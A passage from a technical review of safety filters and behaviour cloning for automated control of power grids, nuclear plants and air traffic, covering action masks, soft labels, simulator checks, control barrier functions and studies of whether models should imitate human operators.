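The set of nine actions, which earlier researchers had picked for the robustness of the resulting grid, was by far the worst in calm conditions but slightly better than the others under attack. A reinforcement learning controller trained under attack also did slightly better with nine actions (6.9%) than with 178 (6.2%). These differences are small, and no controller completed a run under attack, so it doesn't follow that nine actions are enough. But performance in calm conditions is a bad way to choose an action set for emergencies. RL2Grid has this weakness because Marchesini and colleagues ranked the actions by how long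 each kept the grid running in normal conditions.

Van der Sar and colleagues add that greedy pruning may remove actions that do little alone but are valuable in combination. For example, a remedy might need two switching operations, the first of which slightly raises the loading. A greedy controller, which looks only one step ahead, would never choose that first operation, so the operation would never be counted.

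Designers can keep protective actions in the set regardless of their frequency. The winning entry in a 2020 grid-control competition used 500 actions by default and a separate set of 232 when particular lines were out of service. Experts at RTE added 30 actions to another pruned set of 2,000. Designers could also count actions separately for each type of failure and keep the top few for each, so that actions for a rare outage aren't ranked against those for routine congestion.

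None of this gives the model more examples of the protected actions, so it may still assign them a tiny probability. But the actions stay on the list, where a simulator or a person can find them.

### Removing forbidden actions inside the model

Whether some actions are acceptable depends on the state of the system. For example, splitting a substation may be routine, but dangerous while a crew is working there. An *action mask* sets the probability of any action forbidden in the current state to zero.

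For each action a, the network computes a raw score z_a. The mask m(s,a) is 1 if the action is allowed in state s and 0 if it isn't. The policy is then

π(a|s) = m(s,a) · exp(z_a) / Σ_b m(s,b) · exp(z_b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the scores are 2 for splitting substation X, 1 for splitting substation Y and 0 for doing nothing. Without a mask, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a crew is at work at X, the mask removes that action and the other two become 0.73 and 0.27. Splitting Y is still 2.7 times as probable as doing nothing, exactly as before. The mask has removed the model's preferred action without giving it any new information about which of the others is better. (If the mask forbids everything, the denominator is zero and the policy is undefined, so at least one action must always remain.)

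Developers can mask invalid actions only when the model is in use, or during training as well. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking during reinforcement learning still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew. Penalising invalid actions, the common alternative, scaled badly, and the learner sometimes had difficulty reaching even its first reward.

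Training without a mask may also suppress rare actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes how this happens in reinforcement learning. Training lowers the scores of actions that are invalid in the states the learner visits. Because the network uses the same internal features for all states, those actions' scores also fall in states the learner hasn't visited, where they may be valid.

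Behaviour cloning could plausibly have the same problem. When the operator chose an action other than a, the derivative of the loss with respect to a's score, z_a, is π(a|s), so each training step on that example lowers z_a slightly. If a is an emergency action such as disconnecting customers, thousands of routine examples lower its score and only a few raise it. A mask that forbids the action in routine states makes π(a|s) zero there, so those examples no longer lower the score. This follows from the formula, but the 2026 experiments concerned reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect in cloning is unknown.

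### When the mask is wrong

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the available safety methods into masking, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, and moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. All three require a model of which actions are safe, and their guarantees are unavailable without one.

An inaccurate mask can let a dangerous action through or remove the right one, however highly the network scores it. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) describe a case of the second problem in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, found in the standard simulator for grid research. The substation actions specify a busbar for every element, including disconnected lines, but the simulator rejected any action that tried to move a disconnected line. After a single line failure, it therefore rejected all of these substation actions at both ends of that line,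 which is often where a dispatcher would want to act.

The fix was to delete the disconnected lines from the action before submitting it. This change alone raised the average score of an existing reinforcement learning controller from 37.1 to 39.4, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every scenario scores 80. A more sophisticated controller gained only about half a point. The fault had little effect while all lines were in service, so tests in normal conditions would probably not have revealed it.

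Operators' records provide an easy way to test a mask. If the mask forbids an action that an operator took, the policy gives that action a probability of zero and the loss for that example is infinite. In each such case, the operator broke a rule, the log is wrong, or the mask is wrong, and an expert can find out which. The records contain few emergencies, so this test is weakest where a wrong mask would do the most damage. One could also simulate known emergencies and check that the mask allows the standard remedies for each one.

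### Giving credit to more than one action

An ordinary training label marks one action as correct and all others as equally wrong. In a congested grid, several actions may be almost equally good. *Soft labels* give each of these actions a weight based on how well it would work.

Hassouna and colleagues built their labels with a simulator. Whenever a line exceeded 90% of its limit, they simulated each available action a and recorded the highest line loading one step later, ρ(s,a). The label for that action is

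Ψ(a|s) = exp((1 − ρ(s,a))/τ) / Σ_b exp((1 − ρ(s,b))/τ)

The parameter τ, set to 0.01, controls how sharply the credit falls off. Suppose three actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its limit. Their labels are 0.73, 0.27 and about 0.00003, and the network learns to match this whole distribution. Ordinary labels would be 1, 0 and 0, which would make the second action look no better than the third.

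They tested this on a simulated grid with 118 substations and the set of 2,030 actions described above, including RTE's 30. They used 52 week-long scenarios and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The expert was again a greedy program. The scores use the same scale as before.

| Controller | Mean score | Median survival, out of 2,016 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy expert | 37.9 | 1,014 |
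| Graph network, ordinary labels | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| Same, with an N-1 check | 44.4 | 1,299 |

The graph network, which processes the grid as a set of connected components, roughly matched its teacher with ordinary labels and clearly beat it with soft ones. Soft labels also improved a plain network, from 37.5 to 40.7. Hassouna and colleagues suggest that soft labels teach the model which actions work across many states, while the greedy expert picks the best action for the next five minutes even if it leaves the grid in a fragile configuration. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately. The best controller's median run still ended after about four and a half days out of seven.

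The labels come entirely from simulation, which limits what we can learn from this result about copying people. An operator's record contains only the action the operator took. To produce soft labels from it, one would simulate the alternatives in each recorded state and give credit to those that worked. But the operator may have rejected an alternative for a reason the simulator doesn't include, such as a breaker in poor condition, and the soft label would then reward the action the operator was avoiding. A compromise would be to give most of the credit to the operator's action and spread a small remainder over the alternatives.

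Hassouna and colleagues collected no labels for states where no action could resolve the congestion in the next step, so the model never learned which action was least bad in these worst cases.

### Moving a prediction to the nearest valid action

De Jong and colleagues used a network that produces a number between 0 and 1 for each of the grid's generators, loads and line ends, indicating whether to move that element to the other busbar. This format is more compact than a list of actions, but most combinations of moves aren't valid actions. The researchers therefore replaced each set of numbers with the closest valid action, which raised accuracy on the validation data from 76.2% to 78.6%.

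"Closest" here refers to the numbers in the output. Two configurations that differ in the position of one line can produce very different flows, so the nearest valid action may not have the most similar effect. The replacement guarantees that the simulator will accept the action, but not that the action will help.

The rest of the study is the most detailed account so far of a cloned policy operating a grid. The experts were two rule-based programs, not people. Both do nothing while every line is below 97% of its limit. Once a line reaches that level, the greedy expert simulates all actions and takes the one with the lowest maximum line loading. The N-1 expert first looks for actions that keep every line below its limit. Among those, it takes the one with the lowest maximum loading after the worst of a selected group of single-line failures.

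The test grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. De Jong and colleagues collected decisions by the N-1 expert on the intact grid and by the greedy expert with one of six lines out of service for the whole day. They left out failed days and all states below the 97% threshold. They trained five copies of a fully connected network on 196,477 examples and set aside separate scenarios for validation and testing. On average, the copies matched the expert's action in 76.4% of test examples.

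One of the two causes found for the errors was class imbalance. The experts used a few actions very often, and the network predicted the rare ones even less often than the experts used them. But imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy varied a lot between actions of similar frequency and was only 61.1% for the fifth most common action.

The other cause was *class overlap*, in which nearly identical states have different correct actions. In a sample of 2,500 validation examples, the network was right 93.0% of the time when the most similar example had the same expert action, and 44.4% when it had a different one. The experts simulated the next time step using forecasts of generation and demand, while the network saw only the current state. De Jong and colleagues suspect that this difference caused the overlap. If they are right, this is a case of the missing-information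 problem from the previous section, and the forecasts would be easy to add to the network's input.

### Checking a prediction in a simulator

A simulator can reject a bad prediction before it reaches the grid. De Jong and colleagues tested this with several controllers that used the same networks:

- The naive controller carries out the network's action directly.
- The verified controller simulates the action first. If the highest loading would be above the limit and also worse than it is now, the controller does nothing instead.
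- The hybrid controllers act like the verified one until a line exceeds its limit, and then let one of the experts search for an action.

An opponent disconnected a random line for four hours, twice a day, to simulate unplanned outages. The table shows the share of days each controller completed without the grid failing, and its mean time per decision.

| Controller | Intact grid | Unplanned outages | Time per decision |
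|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100% | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
| Naive | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Verified | 98.95% | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Hybrid with greedy expert | 99.85% | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Hybrid with N-1 expert | 99.97% | 95.2% | 93 ms |

A network that chose a different action from the experts' on almost a quarter of the test examples still ran the intact grid successfully on 96% of days. Presumably many of these different actions worked about as well as the experts'.

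The simulator check cut the share of failed days by 72% on the intact grid (from 3.7% to 1.05%), but by only 24% under unplanned outages (from 13.7% to 10.4%). A likely reason is that the check only rejects bad actions and doesn't search for better ones. On a calm day, doing nothing is often an adequate substitute. During an outage the grid may need an action, and the hybrid with the N-1 expert, which searches for one when a line is overloaded, had less than half as many failed days as the verified controller.

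Surprisingly, both hybrids did better than either expert under outages, which imitation alone can't explain. De Jong and colleagues hypothesise that the network's bias against rare actions helped. The experts' most common actions were the best choice in many different states, so they probably lead to robust configurations. Rare actions may be overspecialised, suiting one particular state but leaving the grid vulnerable when a line fails an hour later.

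The hypothesis is plausible and fits the result of Hassouna and colleagues, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to forbid the greedy expert its rarest actions and see whether it completes more days. Even if the bias helps on average, relying on it is dangerous, because the correct action in an unusual emergency is also rare. This experiment was unlikely to expose that danger. The opponent attacked only the six lines that were also missing in parts of the training data, and the greedy expert could cope with the loss of each. The researchers left out lines whose loss made the grid nearly impossible to operate.

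The check covers only the next five minutes and ignores the N-1 rule. The N-1 variant in Hassouna and colleagues' table accounts for the rule by simulating each of the network's ten highest-ranked actions with single lines out of service. With 186 lines, this adds well over a thousand simulations per decision, and it raised the mean score by only 0.6. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) points out that the running time of such methods grows with the number of candidate actions and simulations. On a real grid, the simulator would also start from measurements that may be late or wrong, probably more often just after a fault.

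### Barrier functions for continuous controls

When the action is a quantity, such as a valve opening, a designer can use a *control barrier function*, a mathematical condition that keeps the system inside a safe region as long as the controller satisfies it. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) applies it to imitation learning.

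Let x be the state and u the action, and suppose that the system changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses.

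For a tank whose level x must stay below 10 metres, let u be the rate at which the level rises in metres per hour, and let h = 10 − x. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x). If the copied policy outputs a rise of 1 metre per hour when the level is 6 metres, the limit is 2 and the filter leaves the action unchanged. At 9 metres the limit is 0.5, so the filter lowers the rate to 0.5. At 10 metres it allows no rise. In general, the filter selects the permitted action with the smallest squared distance from the policy's output. If water can arrive faster than the operators can drain it, no permitted action exists near the top and this h is not a valid barrier function.

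Cosner and colleagues ask whether a network can inherit this kind of safety from its expert, without a filter at run time. They prove that it can under certain conditions. The expert must satisfy a stricter version of the inequality, with a safety margin φ. There must be training examples within a small distance of every point on the boundary of the safe region. The network's error on those examples must be at most M, and its action may change by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the margins are large enough, the system then stays in a slightly enlarged region where

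α(h(x)) ≥ −(L·r + M)² / (2φ)

The distance r increases with the spacing between the training examples. In the tank, halving both r and the error M would cut the permitted overshoot to a quarter of its original size.

The condition on the data matters most for learning from operators, because the guarantee depends on examples from the edge of the safe region and competent operators spend almost all their time far from it. A year of routine records could meet every other condition but not this one. Cosner and colleagues could place examples along the boundary in their simulations because the expert was a program. The resulting networks kept an inverted pendulum and a car on a track within their safe regions from all the starting points tested. However, the simulations used smaller margins than the proof requires, so the results support the method but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

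Barrier functions suit tanks, temperatures and generator output better than substation switching, which has no intermediate actions between configurations. They also depend on f and g being accurate. A stuck valve changes g, but the filter would keep calculating safe commands as if the valve still responded to them.

### Limits from written procedures

Nuclear operators follow written procedures for abnormal events and emergencies, and those procedures can also limit what a model does. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) turns a procedure into a graph of 99 nodes representing steps, conditions and equipment. A language model chooses from 25 defined actions, such as adjusting a valve or moving to the next step. Software checks each action before passing it to a reactor simulator, and records any rejection with the reason.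 The same checks would work on a model trained to imitate operators, although this one was not.

In a short demonstration, the system accepted two actions and rejected four that the researchers had submitted to test it. One of the four would have set a feedwater valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another would have tripped the reactor (shut it down rapidly), and the system refused because a trip had no link to the current step of the procedure.

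In that scenario nothing called for a trip, so the refusal was harmless. But shutting down is the main protective action at a reactor, and a filter that treats it like any other action will block it whenever the procedure's author didn't foresee the need. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness of the graph limits how well such restrictions can work. They leave a full check of each action against the purpose of its step to future work.

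One could exempt protective actions, so that the model may request a trip at any step. Unnecessary trips are expensive and stress equipment, so the exemption should probably come with an alarm to the operator and a record of the reason. Reactors also have automatic protection systems that trip them independently. The case for an exemption is stronger in plants without such systems.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds human approval to the procedure graph. The system estimates the operator's mental workload and the probability of human error. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system may only suggest actions, and a person has to approve them. This keeps authority with the operator, but the threshold is most likely to be exceeded during an emergency, when the operator has the least time to consider requests for approval.

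### When the fallback is to do nothing

Most of these filters need a fallback for when they reject an action, and on grids the fallback is usually to do nothing. This is sensible when the grid is operating normally. Marchesini and colleagues found that making one learner stay idle whenever all lines were below 95% of their limits increased the time it kept the 14-substation grid running from 74% to 99% of the month.

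Doing nothing is much worse as a response to danger. In de Jong and colleagues' tests, a controller that never acted got through 60% of days on the intact grid and 47% with unplanned outages. In harsher tests by van der Sar and colleagues, such a controller survived 21% of the time steps when there were no attacks and 2% when there were. An aircraft in conflict that does nothing stays on the course that created the conflict.

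A badly chosen acceptance rule makes this worse. Hassouna and colleagues' standard controller goes down the network's ranking and takes the first action that brings every line below 90% of its limit. If none does, it takes no action. Suppose a line is at 115% and the best available action would bring it to 93%. The rule rejects that action and leaves the line at 115%, where it will trip after three time steps. Their N-1 variant avoids this because it takes the best of its ten candidates even if none is fully satisfactory.

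The threshold that activates the controller can also cause inaction. A controller that activates at 97% would never query the model about a line at 80% of its limit, even if the failure of another line would overload it. Lowering the threshold can worsen performance, though. In runs without attacks, van der Sar and colleagues found that learners trained and run with a threshold of 80% completed 13% of runs, compared with 93% at a threshold of 99%. It would be better to activate the controller when an N-1 check finds a problem, whatever the current loading.

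If the filter rejects the model's proposal during an overload, the controller can search the full action set for the least harmful option, as the hybrids do. It can also call a slower method, like the reactor controller that runs an optimiser whenever it can't certify its network's output, or hand over to the operator. On the 118-substation grid, an overloaded line trips after about 15 minutes, so a controller that does nothing for the first ten leaves the operator about five minutes to decide.

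## How closely do models match human operators, and is matching them the right aim?

Most of the models in the previous section learned to imitate programs. Research on imitating people has mainly been in air traffic control, where a controller can resolve dozens of simulated conflicts in an afternoon. The results are easy to misread if three measures are confused. *Agreement* is how often the model picks the same action as the operator, *acceptance* is how often operators accept the model's advice, and *safety* is whether the aircraft stay apart if someone follows that advice. Nearly all the evidence concerns agreement and acceptance.

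### Cloning eight controllers

Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight experienced controllers as they resolved conflicts in a simulated sector of Singapore's airspace. To resolve a conflict, a controller chooses which aircraft to move, how early, which way and how far to turn it, and where it should rejoin its route. Five models predict the parts of the manoeuvre in sequence, and each prediction becomes an input to the models after it.

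The models identified which aircraft the controller moved with more than 92.7% accuracy. On average, their predictions were within 5.3 nautical miles of where the manoeuvre began, or about 40 seconds of flight at 480 knots, and within 5.3 degrees of the heading. The models tolerated up to 7.5% random noise in the data.

How impressive 92.7% is depends on what a trivial rule would score. *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* reports an earlier experiment by Guleria, Tran and colleagues that gives a rough idea. Two controllers received the same conflicts. Controller A moved the aircraft that was farther from the crossing point in 432 of 612 cases, so a rule that always chose the farther aircraft would be right 71% of the time. Controller B moved the nearer aircraft 323 times and the farther one 248 times, so always choosing the nearer one would be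 right 57% of the time. The models did far better, reaching 95.1% on Controller A's data and 93.7% on Controller B's.

There are two reasons to discount these earlier figures. The conflicts came from five crossing points, with small random changes to the flights' start times, so the test conflicts were probably much like the training conflicts. Guleria and colleagues also describe each conflict partly by the distance from the crossing point at which the manoeuvre began, which is known only after the controller has acted. If the timing model received that distance as an input, that input gave it most of the answer, and its average errors of 0.38 and 0.52 miles are little evidence of how well it predicts.

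Guleria also tested acceptance and found that controllers selected solutions matching their own strategy in over 70% of scenarios. In one exercise, a controller could mark several solutions to the same conflict as acceptable. The controller marked their own original solution in 97% of scenarios, the model's prediction in 78%, and the solution of a colleague with a different style in 68%. With so few controllers, the ten-point gap between the model and the colleague could easily be chance, but the 68% suggests that controllers find many solutions acceptable that they wouldn't have chosen.

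### A separate model for each controller

If controllers have different styles, a model trained on one person might predict that person better than a model trained on everyone. Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues tested this in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2020). Their 12 participants were university staff and students, none of them professional controllers. Each participant completed four 20-minute runs with ten planned conflicts per run. All aircraft flew at the same altitude.

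Whenever a participant gave a command, the software saved an image showing which combinations of heading and speed would lead the aircraft into a conflict. Three image-recognition networks then learned to predict the command's type (heading, speed or "fly direct to a waypoint"), direction and size.

Because plain accuracy rewards a model that always predicts the most common command, van Rooijen and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for two classes is

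MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

where TP and TN count the correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN the wrong ones. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The individual models averaged 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type, so they captured a good deal of each person's behaviour but were far from a close copy.

Individual models beat pooled ones by 0.08 on average. The largest gain was 0.20, for a participant whose model scored 0.72 on that person's own commands and 0.37 on other people's. For two participants, the individual model only matched the pooled ones or did worse. Models did better for participants who used the same kinds of command throughout (a correlation of 0.75).

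The comparison favours individual models, though, because each pooled model received only as many examples as an individual one. That is the right way to test whether people differ, but an organisation with records from 12 controllers could train the pooled model on all of them, and twelve times the data might well improve its performance by more than 0.08. The test was also fairly easy. Participants did two traffic scenarios twice each, and the fourth run served as the test, so the training runs already included the test scenario.

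Some errors arose because the input is a picture of a single moment. Some participants planned several steps ahead and would briefly steer towards a distant aircraft to avoid a near one, which looks like a mistake from the picture alone.

### Do controllers prefer advice in their own style?

In the cleanest test of acceptance, part of an earlier project called MUFASA, researchers showed 16 controllers replays of their own past solutions disguised as computer advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded faster. Because the advice copied the controllers' own solutions exactly, these results are roughly the best that imitation could achieve.

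The MAHALO project then tried it with actual models. Westin and colleagues first had 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden resolve six conflicts six times each. Some weeks later, the same controllers received advice on two of these conflicts from three sources:

- a personal model of the controller's own style
- a group model trained on many controllers' solutions
- an optimised model that ignored the controllers' preferences, and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes

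The advice came with one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the proposed heading, that line plus a diagram of the conflict, or both plus text stating the intended separation. After excluding two controllers with faulty data, the researchers had 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

| Trial | Advice that controllers agreed with more | Separation the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised, over personal and group | 6.6 miles |
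| Italy, conflict B | Depended on the level of explanation | 7.7 miles |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised, over group | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group, over optimised | 10.5 miles |

These results are mixed, probably because the personal advice wasn't well tailored to each controller. The individual networks had too little data to train properly, so the researchers built each personal model by hand from patterns in about six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, turn and separation between repetitions. In the Italian conflict A, with the least explanation, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. The Italian result is therefore weak evidence against matching, but it shows how hard it is to build a faithful personal model from a few dozen examples.

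The separation distance mattered most. Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice, and the closer half mostly responded better. In the Italian conflict B with full explanation, the closer half changed the separation by a median of 0 miles, compared with 2.57 miles for the others. Adjusting the separation distance alone might therefore capture much of what controllers want from personalisation, without cloning everything else they do.

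More explanation had no significant overall effect, though acceptance tended to be lower with it. Lower acceptance isn't necessarily a failure, because stating the intended separation lets a controller see that the system is aiming for 7 miles where they would aim for 10, and reject the advice for a good reason. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from MAHALO that a system doing the right thing doesn't need to be transparent. This conclusion seems hasty, because the controller needs some way to notice when the system is doing the wrong thing.

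Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO shows whether matching makes traffic safer. Controllers might also accept bad advice more easily from an adviser whose style they recognise.

### Several right answers

Even a simple conflict has several solutions. In a presentation of *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2019), van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues show two crossing aircraft, A and B. The controller can steer A behind B, steer B behind or in front of A, or turn both.

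A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the recorded actions. Suppose an aircraft is flying straight at a storm 30 miles ahead. In the data, 60% of controllers turn it 20 degrees right and 40% turn it 20 degrees left. Either turn takes the aircraft about 10 miles from the centre of the storm (30 · sin 20°). The average is a turn of 4 degrees to the right, which takes it about 2 miles from the centre. Training on more data would only bring the model's prediction closer to 4 degrees.

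Dividing the turns into classes avoids the averaging, and MAHALO's networks did this with intervals of mostly five degrees. But a related problem appears when separate models predict the parts of one action. If half the controllers turn aircraft A left and half turn aircraft B right, models that sample the aircraft and the direction independently will produce a combination nobody used, such as A right, half of the time. Guleria's chain of models deals with this by factoring the probability of the whole manoeuvre:

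p(a₁, a₂, …, a₅ | s) = p(a₁|s) · p(a₂|s, a₁) · … · p(a₅|s, a₁, …, a₄)

The model for the direction then takes as input which aircraft will move, but a mistake about the aircraft carries over into every later choice.

Disagreement among operators also limits how often a model can match them. If operators split 60 to 40 between two good actions in some state, a model that always picks the more common one will match them 60% of the time, and no model can do better from that state alone. A second operator drawn from the same group would match the first only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. An accuracy of 60% could therefore come from a poor model or the best possible one, and telling which requires measuring how often operators agree with each other.

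Giving the model the identity of the operator on duty lets it account for disagreement between operators. It doesn't help when the same operator's decisions vary from one day to the next, as they did for most of the MAHALO controllers.

### When the operator was wrong

Behaviour cloning does not distinguish mistakes from correct actions. If operators choose the wrong one of two actions 10% of the time in some state, a well-trained model will give that action a probability of 0.1. A policy that samples its actions will then make the mistake as often as the operators do, while a policy that takes the most probable action will almost never make it, and so will do better than the operators in that state. This is an argument for pooling operators' records, since a colleague's correct decisions can outnumber one operator's mistakes.

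The majority vote only works with enough examples and independent mistakes. Suppose an emergency appears three times in the records, and operators under stress get it wrong 30% of the time. The probability that at least two of the three examples are wrong is 3 · 0.3² · 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%. If more than half the operators make the same mistake, for example because they trained on the same faulty procedure, additional records make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Most participants in the formaldehyde plant simulation failed to control its hardest fault, which suggests that such a shared mistake is plausible, at least among novices.

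### What speaks for matching

Supporters of matching cite predictability as well as acceptance. Cocchioni and colleagues note that people who work alongside a decision-making system often need it to behave consistently. Operators can anticipate a system that acts as they would, and will notice sooner when it goes wrong. But Cocchioni and colleagues also say that machine learning is generally less predictable than conventional conflict-resolution algorithms. Imitation offers this advantage only if the model behaves consistently, and a fixed rule might be more predictable.

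Tacit knowledge is the stronger argument for matching human operators. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes how optimisers produce flight paths that satisfy every mathematical constraint but look erratic to controllers and are awkward to express over the radio. Reinforcement learning agents can issue a stream of tiny heading changes that no pilot would want to follow. Controllers avoid both without thinking about it. Kent and colleagues consider it extremely hard to write such preferences into a cost function, but records of controllers' instructions already contain them.

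### What speaks against it

A model that imitates operators also copies the limits of what they do. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) reports that German grid operators already use algorithms to optimise changes to generation, but their staff often choose switching actions by hand, which limits the scope and quality of those actions. A model trained on those records would learn the same narrow range of actions and have no way of discovering a better one.

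Donkiewicz and colleagues instead optimise switching and generation together, while requiring the grid to survive each single failure on a list. On real networks, their method found useful switching actions that methods deciding the two separately can miss. They discussed seven selected solutions with grid operators, and all seven passed a first assessment. The sample is small and favourable, and the method plans a day ahead instead of reacting within minutes. Still, the result weakens the claim that operators accept only what they would have done themselves.

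The rollout controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues is the best current example of search for real-time control. It generates candidate actions, simulates each over the next ten minutes and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. It kept the grid running in 706 of 764 local runs, compared with 152 when no action was taken. Of the learned components the researchers tried adding, a model that proposed extra actions gave no detectable improvement, a model that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and a policy that chose actions directly got worse with training.

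They caution that these findings apply to the models they tested, not to learned control in general. None of those models imitated human operators, so the result doesn't show that search beats imitation, though it does set a high standard for imitation to meet. The search's obvious weakness is that it accounts only for what its simulator and cost function contain. The simulations leave out unannounced line outages, for example.

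Kent and colleagues instead built Agent Mallard, an air traffic agent, on written rules. It operates in airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes, and has a ranked list of strategies that controllers helped draw up. For two aircraft meeting head-on, it first tries moving each to a parallel lane, then a descent, then a climb, and so on. It simulates each candidate for all traffic in the sector up to an hour ahead, including cases with different winds, slow pilots and lost radio contact. If a manoeuvre creates a new conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that too, up to three levels deep, before it backtracks. If nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to free altitudes and alerts a controller.

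Mallard can only use manoeuvres on its list, so it inherits controllers' habits too. But here people can read and change the list, and the simulation rejects a habitual answer that would fail. The design is promising, but very little of its performance has been measured. The evidence so far consists of walkthroughs with controllers and early tests on a few simple scenarios, and a full assessment by human examiners is still to come.

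Reinforcement learning could in principle outperform both human operators and rule-based systems. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) cites studies in which learned agents matched or beat traditional heuristics in complicated conflicts, but those results don't establish that the agents would outperform human controllers.

### Copying the aim instead of the action

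*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a middle course. It infers the operator's goal from their behaviour, then looks for actions that achieve it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a driving example to compare this with behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features that made the expert's route good. Those features may still apply at a junction the expert never visited.

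Mowbray, Smith and colleagues, in *Using process data to generate an optimal control policy*, applied this to a simulated chemical reactor. They write the unknown reward as a weighted sum of features of the plant,

R = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₆φ₆

such as how close the temperature is to its target and how much error has accumulated. If υ(τ) is the list of feature totals over a whole run τ, the method assumes that runs with a higher reward are exponentially more likely:

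p(τ | α) ∝ exp(α · υ(τ))

Training starts with guessed weights and finds a policy that does well under them. It then compares this policy's feature totals with those in the records and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. For example, if the recorded runs stay closer to the target temperature than the policy's runs do, the weight on staying close to the target goes up.

After four rounds, the policy's totals were close to the recorded ones on all six features. The researchers then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the real objective, and it reached the new targets faster than the original controller and with less overshoot. The approach is attractive because the records give the policy a sensible starting point without limiting how well it can perform.

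However, the "expert" was a conventional automatic controller, not a person. Mowbray and colleagues expect that the method could recover the reasons behind operators' manual adjustments, but they didn't test this. The method also needs a process model and a hand-picked list of features. If the list omits a breaker's condition, no weighting of the features can account for dispatchers' reluctance to use it, whereas a clone might at least learn to avoid it.

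A deeper difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. In ordinary conditions, for example, dispatchers might always be able to relieve an overloaded line without cutting off customers. A model could infer from their records that they dislike disconnecting people, but not how much. In an emergency, they might have to either disconnect 50 MW of demand now or accept a 10% risk of losing 1,000 MW. The expected loss from waiting is 100 MW, so disconnecting is better if every lost megawatt counts the same. A model that weights deliberate disconnection more than twice as heavily as blackout losses will wait instead, even though it fits the routine records as well as a model that weights them equally.

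*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that plan several steps, carry out the first and then plan again. An observer sees only the first action of each plan, which is roughly what an operator's log contains. The paper works out when these actions determine the controller's objective and when an inferred objective predicts the right action in new states. Its analysis covers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which are much simpler than a control room.

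### What would settle the dispute

Studies of matching mostly measure agreement and acceptance, while studies of search mostly measure how long the grid stayed up. None of the work above compares a model that imitates operators with an optimiser, a set of rules and the operators themselves on the same unseen scenarios. Such a comparison would need to give every method the same permitted actions, simulator check and time limit, and judge them by overloads or lost separation. It would also need to score routine and emergency scenarios separately, because a good average could hide failures in emergencies.

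The argument from tacit knowledge needs its own test. Researchers could ask operators to write down the constraints they normally leave unsaid, add these to an optimiser, and have other operators judge its plans and a clone's without knowing which is which. If the judges still object to the optimiser's plans for reasons that don't apply to the clone's, imitation has captured something that people couldn't state. If an afternoon of interviews yields enough constraints to remove those objections, the argument is much weaker.

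Studies of acceptance still need to test whether controllers reject wrong advice as reliably when it matches their own style as when it doesn't. If they do, matching is an easy way to get good advice used. If they accept more wrong advice when it matches their style, the higher acceptance in MUFASA would be a cause for concern.

In the meantime, one can use imitation only to choose among actions that are about equally good. Let J(s,a) be the predicted cost of action a, J* the lowest cost available and δ a small tolerance. The system then proposes

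the action a with the highest π(a|s) among those with J(s,a) ≤ J* + δ

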